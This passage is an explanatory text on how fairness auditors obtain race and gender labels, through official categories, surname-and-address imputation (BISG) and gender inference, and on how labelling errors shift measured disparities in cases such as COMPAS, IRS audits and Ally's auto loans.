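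A single race category can also hide differences within a group. Studies have found that schools and criminal courts treat lighter-skinned Black people better than darker-skinned ones. An audit with one category for "Black" would average over that difference, while a skin-colour scale could reveal it. But the scale can't replace the race category, because people respond to names, accents and neighbourhoods as well as skin.

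The ordinary tick-box is still useful. Hanna and colleagues cite a study by Howell and Emerson that compared five ways of measuring race in the United States. A five-category measure of self-identified race explained the most variation in income, housing and health. This is good evidence for using that measure to describe broad inequality, but weaker evidence for using it to study one recruiter's decisions.

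Auditors have a similar choice with gender, though the entry may also come from an identity document or the sex registered at birth.

### How often the answers differ

In *America's Churning Races* (2017), Carolyn Liebler and colleagues linked people's answers in the 2000 and 2010 US censuses. About 6 percent of people in the linked data, or 9.8 million, gave a different race or Hispanic origin in 2010. Non-Hispanic people who had chosen only white, only Black or only Asian were fairly consistent. Changes were much more common among American Indians, Pacific Islanders and people who had chosen several races. Changing answers are therefore less likely to distort an audit that compares Black and white applicants than one that examines a small Native American group.

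Observers sometimes record a different race from the one people report for themselves, and this happens more often for some groups than others. Elizabeth Arias and colleagues reported in 2016 that US death certificates gave another race for about 40 percent of people who had described themselves as American Indian or Alaska Native, but were highly accurate for Black and white people. Funeral directors record race on the certificate, and they may rely on appearance if they don't ask the family.

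A change in social position may also affect a person's recorded race. Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner studied a long-running US survey in which interviewers recorded each respondent's race as white, Black or other. About a fifth of respondents received more than one classification over two decades. Saperstein and Penner found that events such as imprisonment or going on welfare made people more likely to be seen as Black, and to describe themselves that way. If so, the outcomes that auditors compare between races partly determine how people are classified by race.

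Critics replied that recording errors could produce the same pattern. If interviewers ticked the wrong box at random only 1 percent of the time, about 16 percent of people interviewed 17 times would have at least one wrong entry. Random errors would explain many changes, but they would not by themselves explain why the changes went in a particular direction after a prison sentence.

A new form can change how many people are recorded in each racial category, even if the population stays the same. The number of Americans recorded as having two or more races rose from 9 million (2.9 percent) in 2010 to 33.8 million (10.2 percent) in 2020. Contreras (2026) reports in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* that the Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of the rise to better question design, coding and processing.

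### What auditors know about their labels

ProPublica's 2016 audit of the COMPAS risk score took defendants' race from the records of the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. The office used six labels: Black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American and other. Jeff Larson, one of the journalists who carried out the audit, told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had assigned them. Some police forces ask people their race, while others copy it from state records or rely on an officer's impression. Pamela Oliver, a sociologist who studies imprisonment in Wisconsin, told Hanna and colleagues that a person's recorded race can differ between records even within one jurisdiction.

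The missing information limits what the labels can show, but probably not enough to overturn the result. The most damaging error for the audit would be if deputies were more likely to write "Black" for people with long criminal records, since the software also tends to give those people high scores. Suppose the software flagged 450 of 1,000 Black defendants who did not reoffend, and 230 of 1,000 white defendants who did not. If deputies had wrongly recorded 50 of the flagged white defendants as Black, the corrected rates would be 42 and 27 percent instead of 45 and 23, which is still a large gap. A finding about Hispanic defendants would be less reliable, because the county treated "Hispanic" as a race, and a Black Hispanic defendant could have been put in either group.

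Fairness researchers have often known little about their own labels, or have not explained them to readers. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) examined 60 papers on fairness and race from the 2018 to 2020 meetings of the field's leading conference. Twenty-four discussed race without formal categories, and 12 used a placeholder that could stand for any group. The other 24 named specific categories, using 14 different sets between them. The most common set, used in 11 papers, was Black and white. None of the papers used the exact categories of the US census.

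Only 13 of the 60 papers gave any reason for their choice. Some reasons had little to do with race, such as that an algorithm could handle only two groups or that a larger group made the statistics more stable. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had no race data and wrote that "the first binary feature was used as a substitute sensitive feature". This substitution is acceptable for showing that a method runs, but the result can't be evidence about race.

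One researcher did all the coding, and the sample covers only one conference's first three years, so the counts may not describe current practice. Different questions need different categories, so the variety is not a fault in itself, but the lack of explanation is harder to defend. Of the 24 papers with specific categories, only three reported how they handled multiracial people: one gave them a "mixed" category, one put them under "other" and one left them out.

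That choice can decide the result. In the example below, 40 of 100 applicants who tick only "Black" pass a screening test, as do 50 of 100 who tick only "white" and 14 of 20 who tick both.

| Where the auditor puts the 20 | Black pass rate | White pass rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 40% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Black group only | 45% | 50% | 0.90 |
| White group only | 40% | 53% | 0.75 |
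| Both groups | 45% | 53% | 0.84 |

An auditor could try all four and publish only one, making the same test look better or worse. Abdu and colleagues warn that the current lack of disclosure makes such manipulation possible.

### Learning race-like categories from segregation

Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, doubt that better documentation is enough. They argue that ignoring race in software will reproduce existing inequality, but using racial labels helps preserve categories that societies created to rank people. They propose having software find groups that society has kept apart, without giving it any racial labels.

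The method starts with yes-or-no facts about each person's appearance, social class and national origin. The software adds up these facts for everyone in a neighbourhood to give each neighbourhood a profile. It then uses a standard technique called principal component analysis to find the combination of facts that varies most between neighbourhoods. Each person gets a score on that combination, and a cut-off divides people into two groups that an auditor can compare. A version for social networks uses pairs of connected people instead of neighbourhoods.

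Because the categories come from local data, they could differ between São Paulo and Chicago, and they might include a segregated group that no official form lists. But Benthall and Haynes had not built or tested the system, and they acknowledge that the groups it found might not resemble races. In a city whose neighbourhoods differ mostly in income, for example, it would mainly separate rich from poor. A wealthy Black family might then be placed in the advantaged group, even if lenders treated them worse than their white neighbours.

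Hanna and colleagues agree with much of the diagnosis but reject the proposed replacement. They argue that race is a social construction, but that people still use it to sort one another, and a measure that leaves it out fails to address the problem. Categories based on where people live may also mean little in a study of courts or employers. People would probably treat the new categories as races, just as customers of ancestry-testing companies read racial identities into their results despite geneticists' warnings.

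The first two objections rule out replacing racial categories with learned groups in most audits. A recruiter who rejects Black applicants is responding to a category that already exists, and the auditor has to use that category to detect the discrimination. The learned groups could still be a useful addition for questions about segregation itself. Benthall and Haynes also suggest that every racial label in a dataset should come with a note of who assigned it, when and in what circumstances. This suggestion doesn't depend on their method, and such a note would have answered the question about Broward County.

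### Official categories in the United States

Many US forms take their racial categories from the federal government, which has changed both the categories and who assigns them. The 1890 census had a category for people who were "one-fourth black", and by 1930 the census followed the one-drop rule. Until 1960, census takers decided which category applied. From then on, people increasingly classified themselves, so the same column began to record self-classification instead of observed race.

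In 1977 the OMB issued Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, a standard for all federal agencies that companies and schools also adopted. It had five groups: American Indians and Alaska Natives, Asians and Pacific Islanders, non-Hispanic Blacks, non-Hispanic whites, and Hispanics. The OMB's *Revisions to the Standards for the Classification of Federal Data* (1997) split Asians from Pacific Islanders, made Hispanic origin an ethnicity separate from race, and let people choose more than one race.

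OMB (2024) merged race and ethnicity into one question, and people can still choose as many answers as apply. A Black applicant of Puerto Rican origin can now tick both "Black" and "Hispanic", but an auditor has to decide how to count that applicant. The revision also added a category for Middle Eastern or North African people, whom the earlier standard classified as white.

Adding a "Middle Eastern or North African" category to a form can change an audit's result even if the employer's behavior stays the same. If 100 of 200 white applicants and 20 of 50 Black applicants pass a test, the ratio of the Black pass rate to the white pass rate is 0.80. If 40 of those 200 white applicants tick only the new category, and 12 of the 40 had passed, the white pass rate rises from 50 to 55 percent and the ratio falls to 0.73. The audit can also now report the 30 percent pass rate of those 40 applicants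 separately, because they are no longer counted as white.

The 2024 standard is still officially in force, but its future is uncertain. The Trump administration extended the deadline for agencies to adopt it by six months, to September 2029. In December 2025, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported the first public confirmation that officials were considering not using the new categories. OMB (2026) then extended the deadline for agencies to submit their plans for race data by a year, to March 2027. Datasets that follow the 1997 and 2024 standards will therefore coexist for years, and an auditor who combines them has to check which form each person filled in.

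In September 2026 the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) proposed removing the race and ethnicity questions from the 2030 census form, arguing that the count should be "colorblind" and that race is irrelevant to it. The Bureau would still ask about race in other surveys and could take race data from government records. According to Contreras, the proposal leaves open whether records would replace people's own answers. If they did, some people's entries might reflect an official's impression rather than their own answer, and the national figures would no longer measure quite the same thing. Removing the questions would also affect auditors who have no race data and estimate race from names and addresses, because they rely on census counts.

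### France's restrictions on racial data

In France, a 1978 law prohibits, with limited exceptions, processing data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin, and the census has no question about race. In 2007 the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution, ruled that studies of diversity and discrimination could use objective facts but could not be based on race or ethnic origin. Researchers therefore often use nationality and the countries where people and their parents were born instead.

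Defenders of the policy argue that official racial categories encourage people to see one another as members of races, and they can point to the use of such records to persecute Jews during the German occupation of France. The drawback is that birthplace is a poor indicator of how people look to an employer. A Black woman whose parents were born in Paris has the same entries as a white woman whose parents were born there. If the column records only nationality, a Black man whose family comes from Guadeloupe, which is part of France, has the same entry as a white man whose family comes from Paris. An employer could discriminate against both Black applicants, and an audit based on these columns would show no gap.

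### Official definitions of sex

Until recently, many official forms used "sex" and "gender" interchangeably or left people to decide what the question meant. On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed an order that defined sex for US federal purposes as "an individual's immutable biological classification as either male or female". The order required agencies to use that definition on forms and to stop asking about gender identity. The EEOC removed the "X" option from its intake process for discrimination complaints. It also stopped accepting counts of non-binary workers, which employers had been able to add as a comment in their annual workforce reports.

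An employer that follows the new rule has to list a non-binary employee as "male" or "female" or leave the person out, so auditors can no longer use the reports to see whether non-binary employees fare worse. For other employees, the definition has changed more than the data, because most forms rely on what people tick and nobody checks the answer against a medical examination. A trans woman who ticked "female" in 2024 may do so again, and the column would then still record self-classification, although its heading now officially refers to biological sex. By contrast, the State Department adopted a policy of showing sex at birth on passports, and in November 2025 the Supreme Court allowed it to enforce the policy while a lawsuit continued. A database that takes sex from passports could therefore change a person's entry when the passport is renewed.

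The UK Supreme Court ruled in April 2025 that "sex" in the Equality Act, Great Britain's main anti-discrimination law, means biological sex. A certificate that legally recognises a trans woman's gender doesn't make her a woman under the Act. But the judges noted that she could still claim sex discrimination if an employer treated her worse because it perceived her as a woman. An audit that recorded only biological sex could miss such discrimination.

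A month earlier, a review for the British government by the sociologist Alice Sullivan had found that public bodies recorded sex inconsistently, and that some had replaced it with gender identity. Sullivan recommended asking about sex by default and about gender identity separately. Recording both would let an auditor use whichever suits the purpose, but the gender identity question is difficult to word. The 2021 census of England and Wales asked people whether the gender they identified with was the same as their sex registered at birth. About 262,000 people, or 0.5 percent, answered no. People with poor English were over-represented among them, which suggests that some had misunderstood the question. When a group is that small, mistakes by a tiny fraction of everyone else can make up a large part of it. The statistics lost their official accreditation in 2024.

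## Inferring race and gender when no record exists

Many lenders, insurers and websites have no data on race, and some have none on gender. An auditor could ask people directly, but the law may forbid it, and few people may answer. The usual alternative is imputation, which means estimating the missing labels from other data, such as names and addresses.

### Why the labels are missing

In the United States, one reason is credit law. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars lenders from asking applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The FDIC, a federal bank supervisor, lists a few exceptions, such as self-tests in which lenders check their own compliance. Mortgages are another exception, because a separate law requires lenders to report applicants' race and ethnicity. The ban was intended to keep prejudiced loan officers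 from learning an applicant's race, but as a result a car-loan company usually lacks the records needed to check whether its Black customers pay more.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets companies process "special categories" of personal data only under strict conditions, such as explicit consent. These categories include racial or ethnic origin but not sex or gender, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, which lists them alongside the AI Act's new rules on bias detection. European auditors can therefore usually study differences between women and men more easily than differences between ethnic groups.

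The EU's AI Act originally made an exception that let companies developing "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, process special categories of data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* extended the exception to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the developers and users of other AI systems. A bank that bought its credit-scoring software from another company can now process data on customers' ethnic origin to check the software for bias.

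The processing must be strictly necessary, and the bank has to meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the bank documents it.
4. No other party receives or sees the data.
5. The bank deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
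6. The bank's records explain why it needed the data.

The fourth condition could hinder independent audits, since an outside auditor is another party. Even with the exception, a bank that has never collected data on ethnic origin must ask for it or infer it, and inferring it may still fall under the restrictions. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the restrictions also cover data from which someone could deduce sensitive information, such as a spouse's name that reveals a person's sexual orientation.

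Even where the law allows companies to ask about race and gender, they often prefer not to. Andrus and Villeneuve explain in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* that most legal teams advise against collecting such data unless the law requires it. A company that finds discrimination and has no plan to fix it may be in a worse legal position than one that never looked. Customers may also be suspicious of the question. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* that about 6 percent of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race in its voluntary survey. Those who answered may differ from those who didn't. LinkedIn tried to adjust for this statistically, and the adjusted estimates had the right direction, but their size was unreliable.

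A company can also pay people to label photographs or profiles. This costs too much for large datasets, though Andrus and Villeneuve think it can work well for a small audit of discrimination based on perceived race or gender. Inference by software is common because it is cheap and can classify millions of people, but it is often inaccurate, and people may never know they have been classified.

### Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding

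The best-known method for inferring race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed to study disparities in care. It combines two clues, a person's surname and where the person lives. For a person with surname *s* who lives in area *g*, the probability of belonging to racial group *r* is:

P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) ÷ Σ [P(*r′* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r′*)]

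P(*r* | *s*) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. P(*g* | *r*) is the share of the group's members who live in that area. The sum at the end adds the same product for every group so that the probabilities total 1. Both sets of figures come from census tables.

Suppose that half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and that 0.4 percent of all Black people live in a certain area, compared with 0.1 percent of all white people. For someone with that surname in that area, the probability of being Black is (0.5 × 0.004) ÷ (0.5 × 0.004 + 0.5 × 0.001) = 0.8. This is true even if the area has more white residents than Black residents. For example, if white people outnumber Black people five to one nationally, the area has five white residents for every four Black residents.

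The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname gives no information about where someone lives. Families break this assumption because relatives often share a surname and live near one another. If a large white family with the surname in the example lived in that area, BISG would still give each of them a 0.8 probability of being Black.

A later version adds first names, which helps distinguish people with common surnames. It assumes that first names are independent of surnames and location within each group. In either version, a woman's inferred race can change just because she takes her husband's surname.

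The census tables record the race that people selected, so BISG estimates how people classify themselves. Even a perfectly accurate estimate could be the wrong label for an audit of a recruiter who meets applicants in person, because the recruiter may respond to the race they perceive.

### How errors shrink or enlarge a gap

Suppose a lender approves 60 percent of Black applicants and 80 percent of white applicants. An auditor who doesn't know anyone's race uses software to infer it and sort the applicants into two groups. The group labelled Black is 75 percent Black and 25 percent white, and the group labelled white is 95 percent white and 5 percent Black.

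If the labelling errors are unrelated to the lender's decisions, the measured approval rates are:

- labelled Black: 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 80 = 65 percent
- labelled white: 0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 80 = 79 percent

The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 14 because each group contains some members of the other. The ratio of the two rates has risen from 0.75 to 0.82, which would move the lender above the four-fifths threshold.

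"Unrelated" here means that, within each race, the lender approves mislabelled people at the same rate as correctly labelled ones. That is often false. Software that uses addresses tends to label residents of heavily Black neighbourhoods as Black, and the lender may approve applicants from those neighbourhoods less often, whatever their race. The table below shows 2,400 applicants, with true approval rates of 60 and 80 percent in both columns.

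| Applicants | Approved if errors are unrelated to decisions | Approved if both depend on neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| 300 Black, labelled Black | 180 | 165 |
| 100 white, labelled Black | 80 | 55 |
| 100 Black, labelled white | 60 | 75 |
| 1,900 white, labelled white | 1,520 | 1,545 |
| Measured rates | 65% and 79% | 55% and 81% |
| Measured gap | 14 points | 26 points |

The software makes the same number of errors in both columns. In the second column, the measured gap is larger than the true 20-point gap because the white applicants mislabeled as Black have low approval rates and the Black applicants mislabeled as white have high ones.

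Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) found something similar with real names and addresses in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. They used the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. They assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for someone of the same age, gender and ZIP code with a clean driving record and good credit. They then labelled each voter with the most probable race, inferred from first name, surname and ZIP code.

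About 74 percent of the voters labelled Black were Black. The software labelled only 65 percent of the Black voters as Black, and labelled most of the other Black voters white. The next table shows how much more each group paid per month than white voters. The middle column shows what the gap would have been if mislabelled voters had all paid the average for their actual race.

| Group | Gap by reported race | Gap if errors were unrelated to premiums | Gap by inferred race |
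|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

Inferring race enlarged the premium gap for Black voters by 29 percent but shrank the other two gaps. Mixing the groups alone would have reduced all three, so the increase must come from errors related to premiums. Xin and colleagues found that errors were larger in ZIP codes where the racial make-up was far from the state average, and that the errors were still related to premiums after accounting for that make-up and for local income, poverty and unemployment. After adjustment for age, gender and those local conditions, the gap for Black voters was $1.74 by reported race and $2.27 by inferred race.

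The distortion is probably large partly because the study's premiums vary only by ZIP code, age and gender, so they depend heavily on the same address that the software uses to infer race. A disparity in an outcome less closely tied to location might be exaggerated less. The study is still good evidence against the common defence that imputed labels can only understate a disparity. Regulators in Colorado and New York have considered letting insurers use inferred race to test for discrimination, but a regulator who saw a gap of $3.42 could not tell whether the true gap was larger or smaller.

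### Bounds and corrections

An auditor can do more with the probabilities than label each person with the most likely race. Suppose 200 people from one area, all either Black or white, apply for loans. Half of them share one surname, and BISG gives each a 0.9 probability of being Black. The other half share another surname, and BISG gives each a probability of 0.1. The lender approves 60 of the first hundred and 80 of the second. The four methods below all use this same information.

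| Method | Black approval rate | White approval rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label everyone with the likelier race | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Weight each person by the probabilities | 62% | 78% | 16 points |
| Use surnames to correct the estimate | 57.5% | 82.5% | 25 points |
| Calculate every possible result | 50–70% | 70–90% | 0–40 points |

The weighting method counts each person in the first hundred as nine-tenths Black and one-tenth white. This gives an approval rate of (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 80) ÷ 100 = 62 percent for Black applicants. The method avoids assigning a race to anyone. But it is correct only if the lender approves Black and white applicants with the same surname and area at the same rate. If the lender turns down Black applicants more often than white neighbours with the same surname, weighting will understate the gap.

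In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race Is Not Observed* (2025), Cory McCartan and colleagues instead assume that surname makes no difference to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same area and share any other recorded characteristics. In the example, Black applicants with either surname then have approval rate *B*, and white applicants with either surname have approval rate *W*. The two surnames give two equations, 0.9*B* + 0.1*W* = 60 and 0.1*B* + 0.9*W* = 80, whose solution is *B* = 57.5 and *W* = 82.5. When McCartan and colleagues tested their full method on party registration among North Carolina voters, whose race they knew, it reduced the error of standard BISG estimates by up to 84 percent.

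That strongly supports the method where nobody reacts to the surname itself. The assumption is less plausible for a recruiter reading résumés, who may treat two Black applicants differently because one has a surname that sounds Black. It can also fail if a broad racial category contains groups with different surnames and incomes, such as Indian and Hmong Americans, whom the census counts as Asian.

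In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2022), Nathan Kallus and colleagues show how much the auditor can conclude without such assumptions. The auditor has one source that links names and addresses to race and another that links them to decisions, but neither links race to decisions. Many different disparities could fit both sources, so Kallus and colleagues calculate the full range.

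In the example, about 90 of the first hundred applicants are Black and 10 are white, and the lender refused 40 of the hundred. At most 10 of those refused were white, so 30 to 40 were Black, and 50 to 60 of the 90 Black applicants got loans. In the second hundred, between 0 and 10 of the 10 Black applicants got loans. The lender therefore approved 50 to 70 of the 100 Black applicants, and the gap is between 0 and 40 points. An auditor who reports only the 16 or the 25 is relying on an assumption to choose a point in that range. Better information narrows the range. If the surnames had given probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it would be 18 to 22 points.

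### Racial disparities in US tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't record taxpayers' race or use it to decide whom to audit. Hadi Elzayn and colleagues nevertheless found a large racial disparity in audits (*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, 2025). They examined about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and used names and locations to infer the probability that each taxpayer was Black.

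They then calculated two estimates that can err in opposite directions. The first weighted taxpayers by their probabilities, as in the example above. This estimate is too low if, among taxpayers with the same inferred probability, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others. The second drew a straight line through the audit rates at different probabilities and extended it to 0 and 1. This method gives the 25-point gap in the loan example. Its estimate is too high if, among taxpayers of the same race, the IRS more often audits those whose names and addresses make them seem more likely to be Black.

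If both conditions hold, the true disparity lies between the two estimates. Elzayn and colleagues checked the conditions using North Carolina taxpayers whose race they could find in voter records, and the evidence supported both. They concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of non-Black taxpayers.

Much of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. The IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants. Black taxpayers also claim the credit more often than others, but that explained only a small part of the disparity.

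Elzayn and colleagues then simulated other ways of choosing whom to audit. Selecting the people who had probably underreported the most tax would not have led to more audits of Black taxpayers. Three other policies tended to raise their audit rate: trying to avoid audits that find nothing wrong, looking for wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax, and limiting the number of more complicated audits. A policy that sounds neutral can therefore produce a racial disparity without using any information about race.

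The study shows that an audit can reach a firm conclusion without knowing anyone's race. The lower estimate is almost three times the rate for other taxpayers, so even without an exact figure, the researchers could conclude that a large disparity existed, provided that the errors they checked in North Carolina run in the same direction elsewhere. In May 2023, the IRS commissioner told the Senate that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that it might be auditing Black taxpayers at higher rates.

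### The Ally auto-lending case

Regulators had already used BISG to seek money from a lender. Ally financed car loans that customers arranged through dealers, and let dealers add to the interest rate. In December 2013, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Justice Department ordered Ally to pay $80 million to borrowers and $18 million in penalties, on the grounds that dealers had charged Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers more than white borrowers. Ally had no record of its borrowers' race, so the CFPB estimated it from surnames and addresses.

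Arthur Baines and Marsha Courchane challenged this approach in a 2014 study for the American Financial Services Association, a trade group for lenders. They applied BISG to mortgage applicants, whose race lenders do record, and found that it tended to overstate racial disparities. They also argued that the CFPB should have accounted for other differences between loans. Republican staff in the House of Representatives called the method "junk science" in a 2015 report.

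A lenders' trade group had an interest in that result, but the North Carolina insurance study, which had no such sponsor, also found that BISG can enlarge a gap. Other researchers have found that inferred race understates disparities in lending. We can't tell from BISG's average accuracy which error occurred at Ally, because that depends on whether the mislabelled borrowers paid unusually high or low markups. The CFPB could have made a stronger case by reporting a range for the gap, as Elzayn and colleagues later did for tax audits, and showing whether the whole range was above zero.

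The settlement also used the probabilities to help decide who would be paid, which is harder to defend. An estimate for 100,000 borrowers can be accurate even if many of the individual labels are wrong, but a wrong label can send a payment to the wrong person. If the administrators pay 1,000 people who each have a 0.9 probability of belonging to an affected group, they should expect about 100 of them to be outside it. In 2018, Congress repealed the CFPB's 2013 guidance on this kind of car lending.

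### LinkedIn's encrypted measurements

LinkedIn uses BISG to check whether its ranking systems treat racial groups differently. The process is designed so that nobody at the company can look up a member's inferred race. Osoba and colleagues, who are current or former LinkedIn employees, describe splitting the calculation between two teams, one that holds the race probabilities and another that holds the ranking system's scores and outcomes.

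The first team randomly changes about one in twenty of the answers from the 6 percent of US members who stated their race, then combines the answers with BISG estimates. It also slightly lowers the most confident probabilities, so that nobody can tell which members answered the survey. Each team then encrypts its data, and software matches the two files using encrypted member numbers. The first team calculates weighted totals from outcomes that it can't read, and the second team decrypts only the totals. The software then deletes the individual records.

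LinkedIn has reported audit results for two systems. The audit of a system that ranks members compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members, as one group, with everyone else. It found no statistically significant evidence that the system ranked either group too high or too low in the top six places. The audit of a system that recommends items to members found no significant difference in recommendation quality across six racial groups.

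These results are weaker evidence of equal treatment than they may appear. The calculation weights people by their estimated probability of belonging to each race, so it would understate a disparity between members of different races who share a surname and a ZIP code. In the second audit, LinkedIn compared groups by checking whether their margins of error overlapped, but margins can overlap even when a direct test would find a significant difference. LinkedIn also left out members in states whose privacy laws restrict such processing. Every group in this audit received lower-quality recommendations than the average for all the system's users. Osoba and colleagues attribute this mainly to these geographical restrictions.

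These statistical problems don't affect the privacy protections. A company could keep the encryption and replace the weighted average with a range, although that might require more complicated calculations on encrypted data.

### Inferring gender: valid but illegitimate

Software can infer gender from first names, photographs or voices. This raises statistical problems similar to those of inferring race, but many critics object even when the inference is accurate. In *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Os Keyes reviewed research on automatic gender recognition and found that most of it treated gender as binary, fixed and detectable from the body. Keyes concluded that a trans-inclusive system that defines people's gender without their consent is "a contradiction in terms".

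Dong and Wang agree with much of this but think an audit based on inferred gender can still produce a correct result. They distinguish the validity of a measurement from the legitimacy of a prediction. A measurement is valid if it supports the conclusion the auditor draws from it. A prediction is illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, including their ability to have others recognise it.

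By that standard, every gender prediction is illegitimate to some degree. A wrong guess misgenders someone, and even a correct one treats gender as something an outsider can determine. Both reinforce the idea that certain names or faces belong to women or men, and most software offers only those two labels. Dong and Wang compare such predictions to infringing a right, which is wrong unless there is a good enough justification, so they don't rule out every prediction.

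An audit can provide that justification because some discrimination depends on how others perceive a person. Dong and Wang use the writer Julia Serano's distinction between traditional sexism, which favours men and masculinity over women and femininity, and oppositional sexism, which targets people who depart from gender norms, including trans and nonbinary people. A recruiter who rejects applicants with women's names is practising traditional sexism, and doesn't need to know how any of them identify. Dong and Wang give four examples of how the source of a label affects an audit.

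| Source of the label | Valid for | Invalid for |
|---|---|---|
| People's own statements of gender identity | Pay differences | Discrimination by online recruiters |
| Perceived gender, inferred from online photographs | Discrimination by online recruiters | Pay differences |

"Invalid" is too strong for some of these cases. Most people recruiters perceive as women also describe themselves as women, so an audit based on self-description would detect much of the recruiters' discrimination. The mismatch between perception and self-description matters most when it affects many applicants or the disparity is small.

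Dong and Wang recommend defining the label narrowly to make the inference more accurate and less presumptuous. An auditor of résumé screening could ask recruiters which gender they associate with each name and record "perceived gender based on name" instead of "gender". Name lists need to fit the setting, since "Juan" is a man's name in Spanish but may also be the romanised form of a character common in Chinese women's names. Auditors should use the estimates only for group totals, and only if they can't reasonably get people's own answers. The objection is weaker for AI-generated images because there is nobody to misgender, but counting the "women" in pictures of nurses still relies on norms about how women look.

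Keyes could reply that software built for an audit can be used for other purposes, such as deciding who may enter a women's toilet, a danger Keyes has warned about. This is a strong objection to building face-recognition software for audits, because the software works on anyone who walks past a camera. The objection is weaker for a list of names that recruiters have rated, which would be of little use for controlling who enters a toilet, though an advertiser could still misuse it. But refusing to infer gender at all could leave a recruiter's discrimination against women undetected if the employer has no other records.

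People who reject Keyes's premise may also reject the charge of illegitimacy. Someone who thinks, like Alex Byrne, that women are adult human females won't accept that people have special authority over their own gender. But both that person and Keyes can accept an audit's finding that recruiters rejected more applicants with women's names, because the finding doesn't depend on which applicants were women.

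### Testing the argument on a nonbinary applicant

Suppose a recruiter rejects a nonbinary applicant named Emily because the recruiter assumes Emily is a woman. An audit that infers perceived gender from names will put Emily among the applicants perceived as women, which is the right group for detecting this discrimination. The label misdescribes Emily's gender, and Emily might reasonably object to it, but it makes the measurement more accurate.

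Now suppose Emily's résumé gives the pronouns "they/them", and the recruiter rejects every applicant who does this. The audit will still count Emily as a woman. Imagine 1,000 applicants, of whom 490 are women, 490 are men and 20 are nonbinary. Of the nonbinary applicants, 10 have names that recruiters associate with women and 10 have names they associate with men. The recruiter accepts half the women, half the men and none of the nonbinary applicants.

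| Group in the audit | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Names associated with women | 245 of 500 | 49% |
| Names associated with men | 245 of 500 | 49% |

The ratio is 1.00, although the recruiter has rejected all 20 nonbinary applicants. The result is valid evidence that the recruiter didn't favour men over women, but it provides no evidence about the treatment of nonbinary people. Using probabilities instead of labels would not help, because software that gives the name "Alex" a 0.5 probability of belonging to a woman assigns the other 0.5 to a man, leaving no probability that the person is nonbinary.

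Dong and Wang accept this limit and call for new methods to measure oppositional sexism. In this case, the auditor could avoid guessing anyone's gender by sorting résumés by the pronouns applicants wrote on them. This would show that the recruiter accepted none of the 20 applicants who wrote "they/them". It would miss nonbinary applicants who left their pronouns off, perhaps because they expected to be rejected. The auditor would have to ask them to learn how they fared.

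## Statistical fairness criteria and the groups they compare

An auditor who has race or gender labels, whether supplied by people or inferred by software, still has to choose what to compare. Researchers have proposed many comparisons as tests of fairness, and a system can pass one while failing another. Philosophers disagree about which of these tests, if any, a fair system has to pass. Part of their disagreement is about whether races differ in some relevant way from other groups that people could be divided into.

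### The main criteria

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10. Its maker, Northpointe, labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) checked scores from Broward County, Florida, against court records of new arrests within two years. It treated any medium or high score, called a flag in the table, as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. In the table, "reoffended" means that police arrested the person again, and the race labels are the ones the sheriff's office used.

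| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No flag, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Flag, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| No flag, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Flag, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |

Four common criteria each require one figure from such a table to be the same in every group.

| Criterion | What has to be equal | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Share of the whole group that gets the favourable decision, here no flag | 41% | 65% |
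| Equal false positive rates | Share with a flag, among people who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Equal false negative rates | Share with no flag, among people who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive parity | Share who reoffended, among people with a flag | 63% | 59% |

The last figure is also called the positive predictive value (PPV). "Equalized odds" means that both error rates are equal across groups.

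The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who were flagged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy words its definition as the share of flagged people who did not reoffend, which would reverse the finding. That share was 37 percent for Black defendants and 41 percent for white defendants, so COMPAS would look slightly worse for white defendants.

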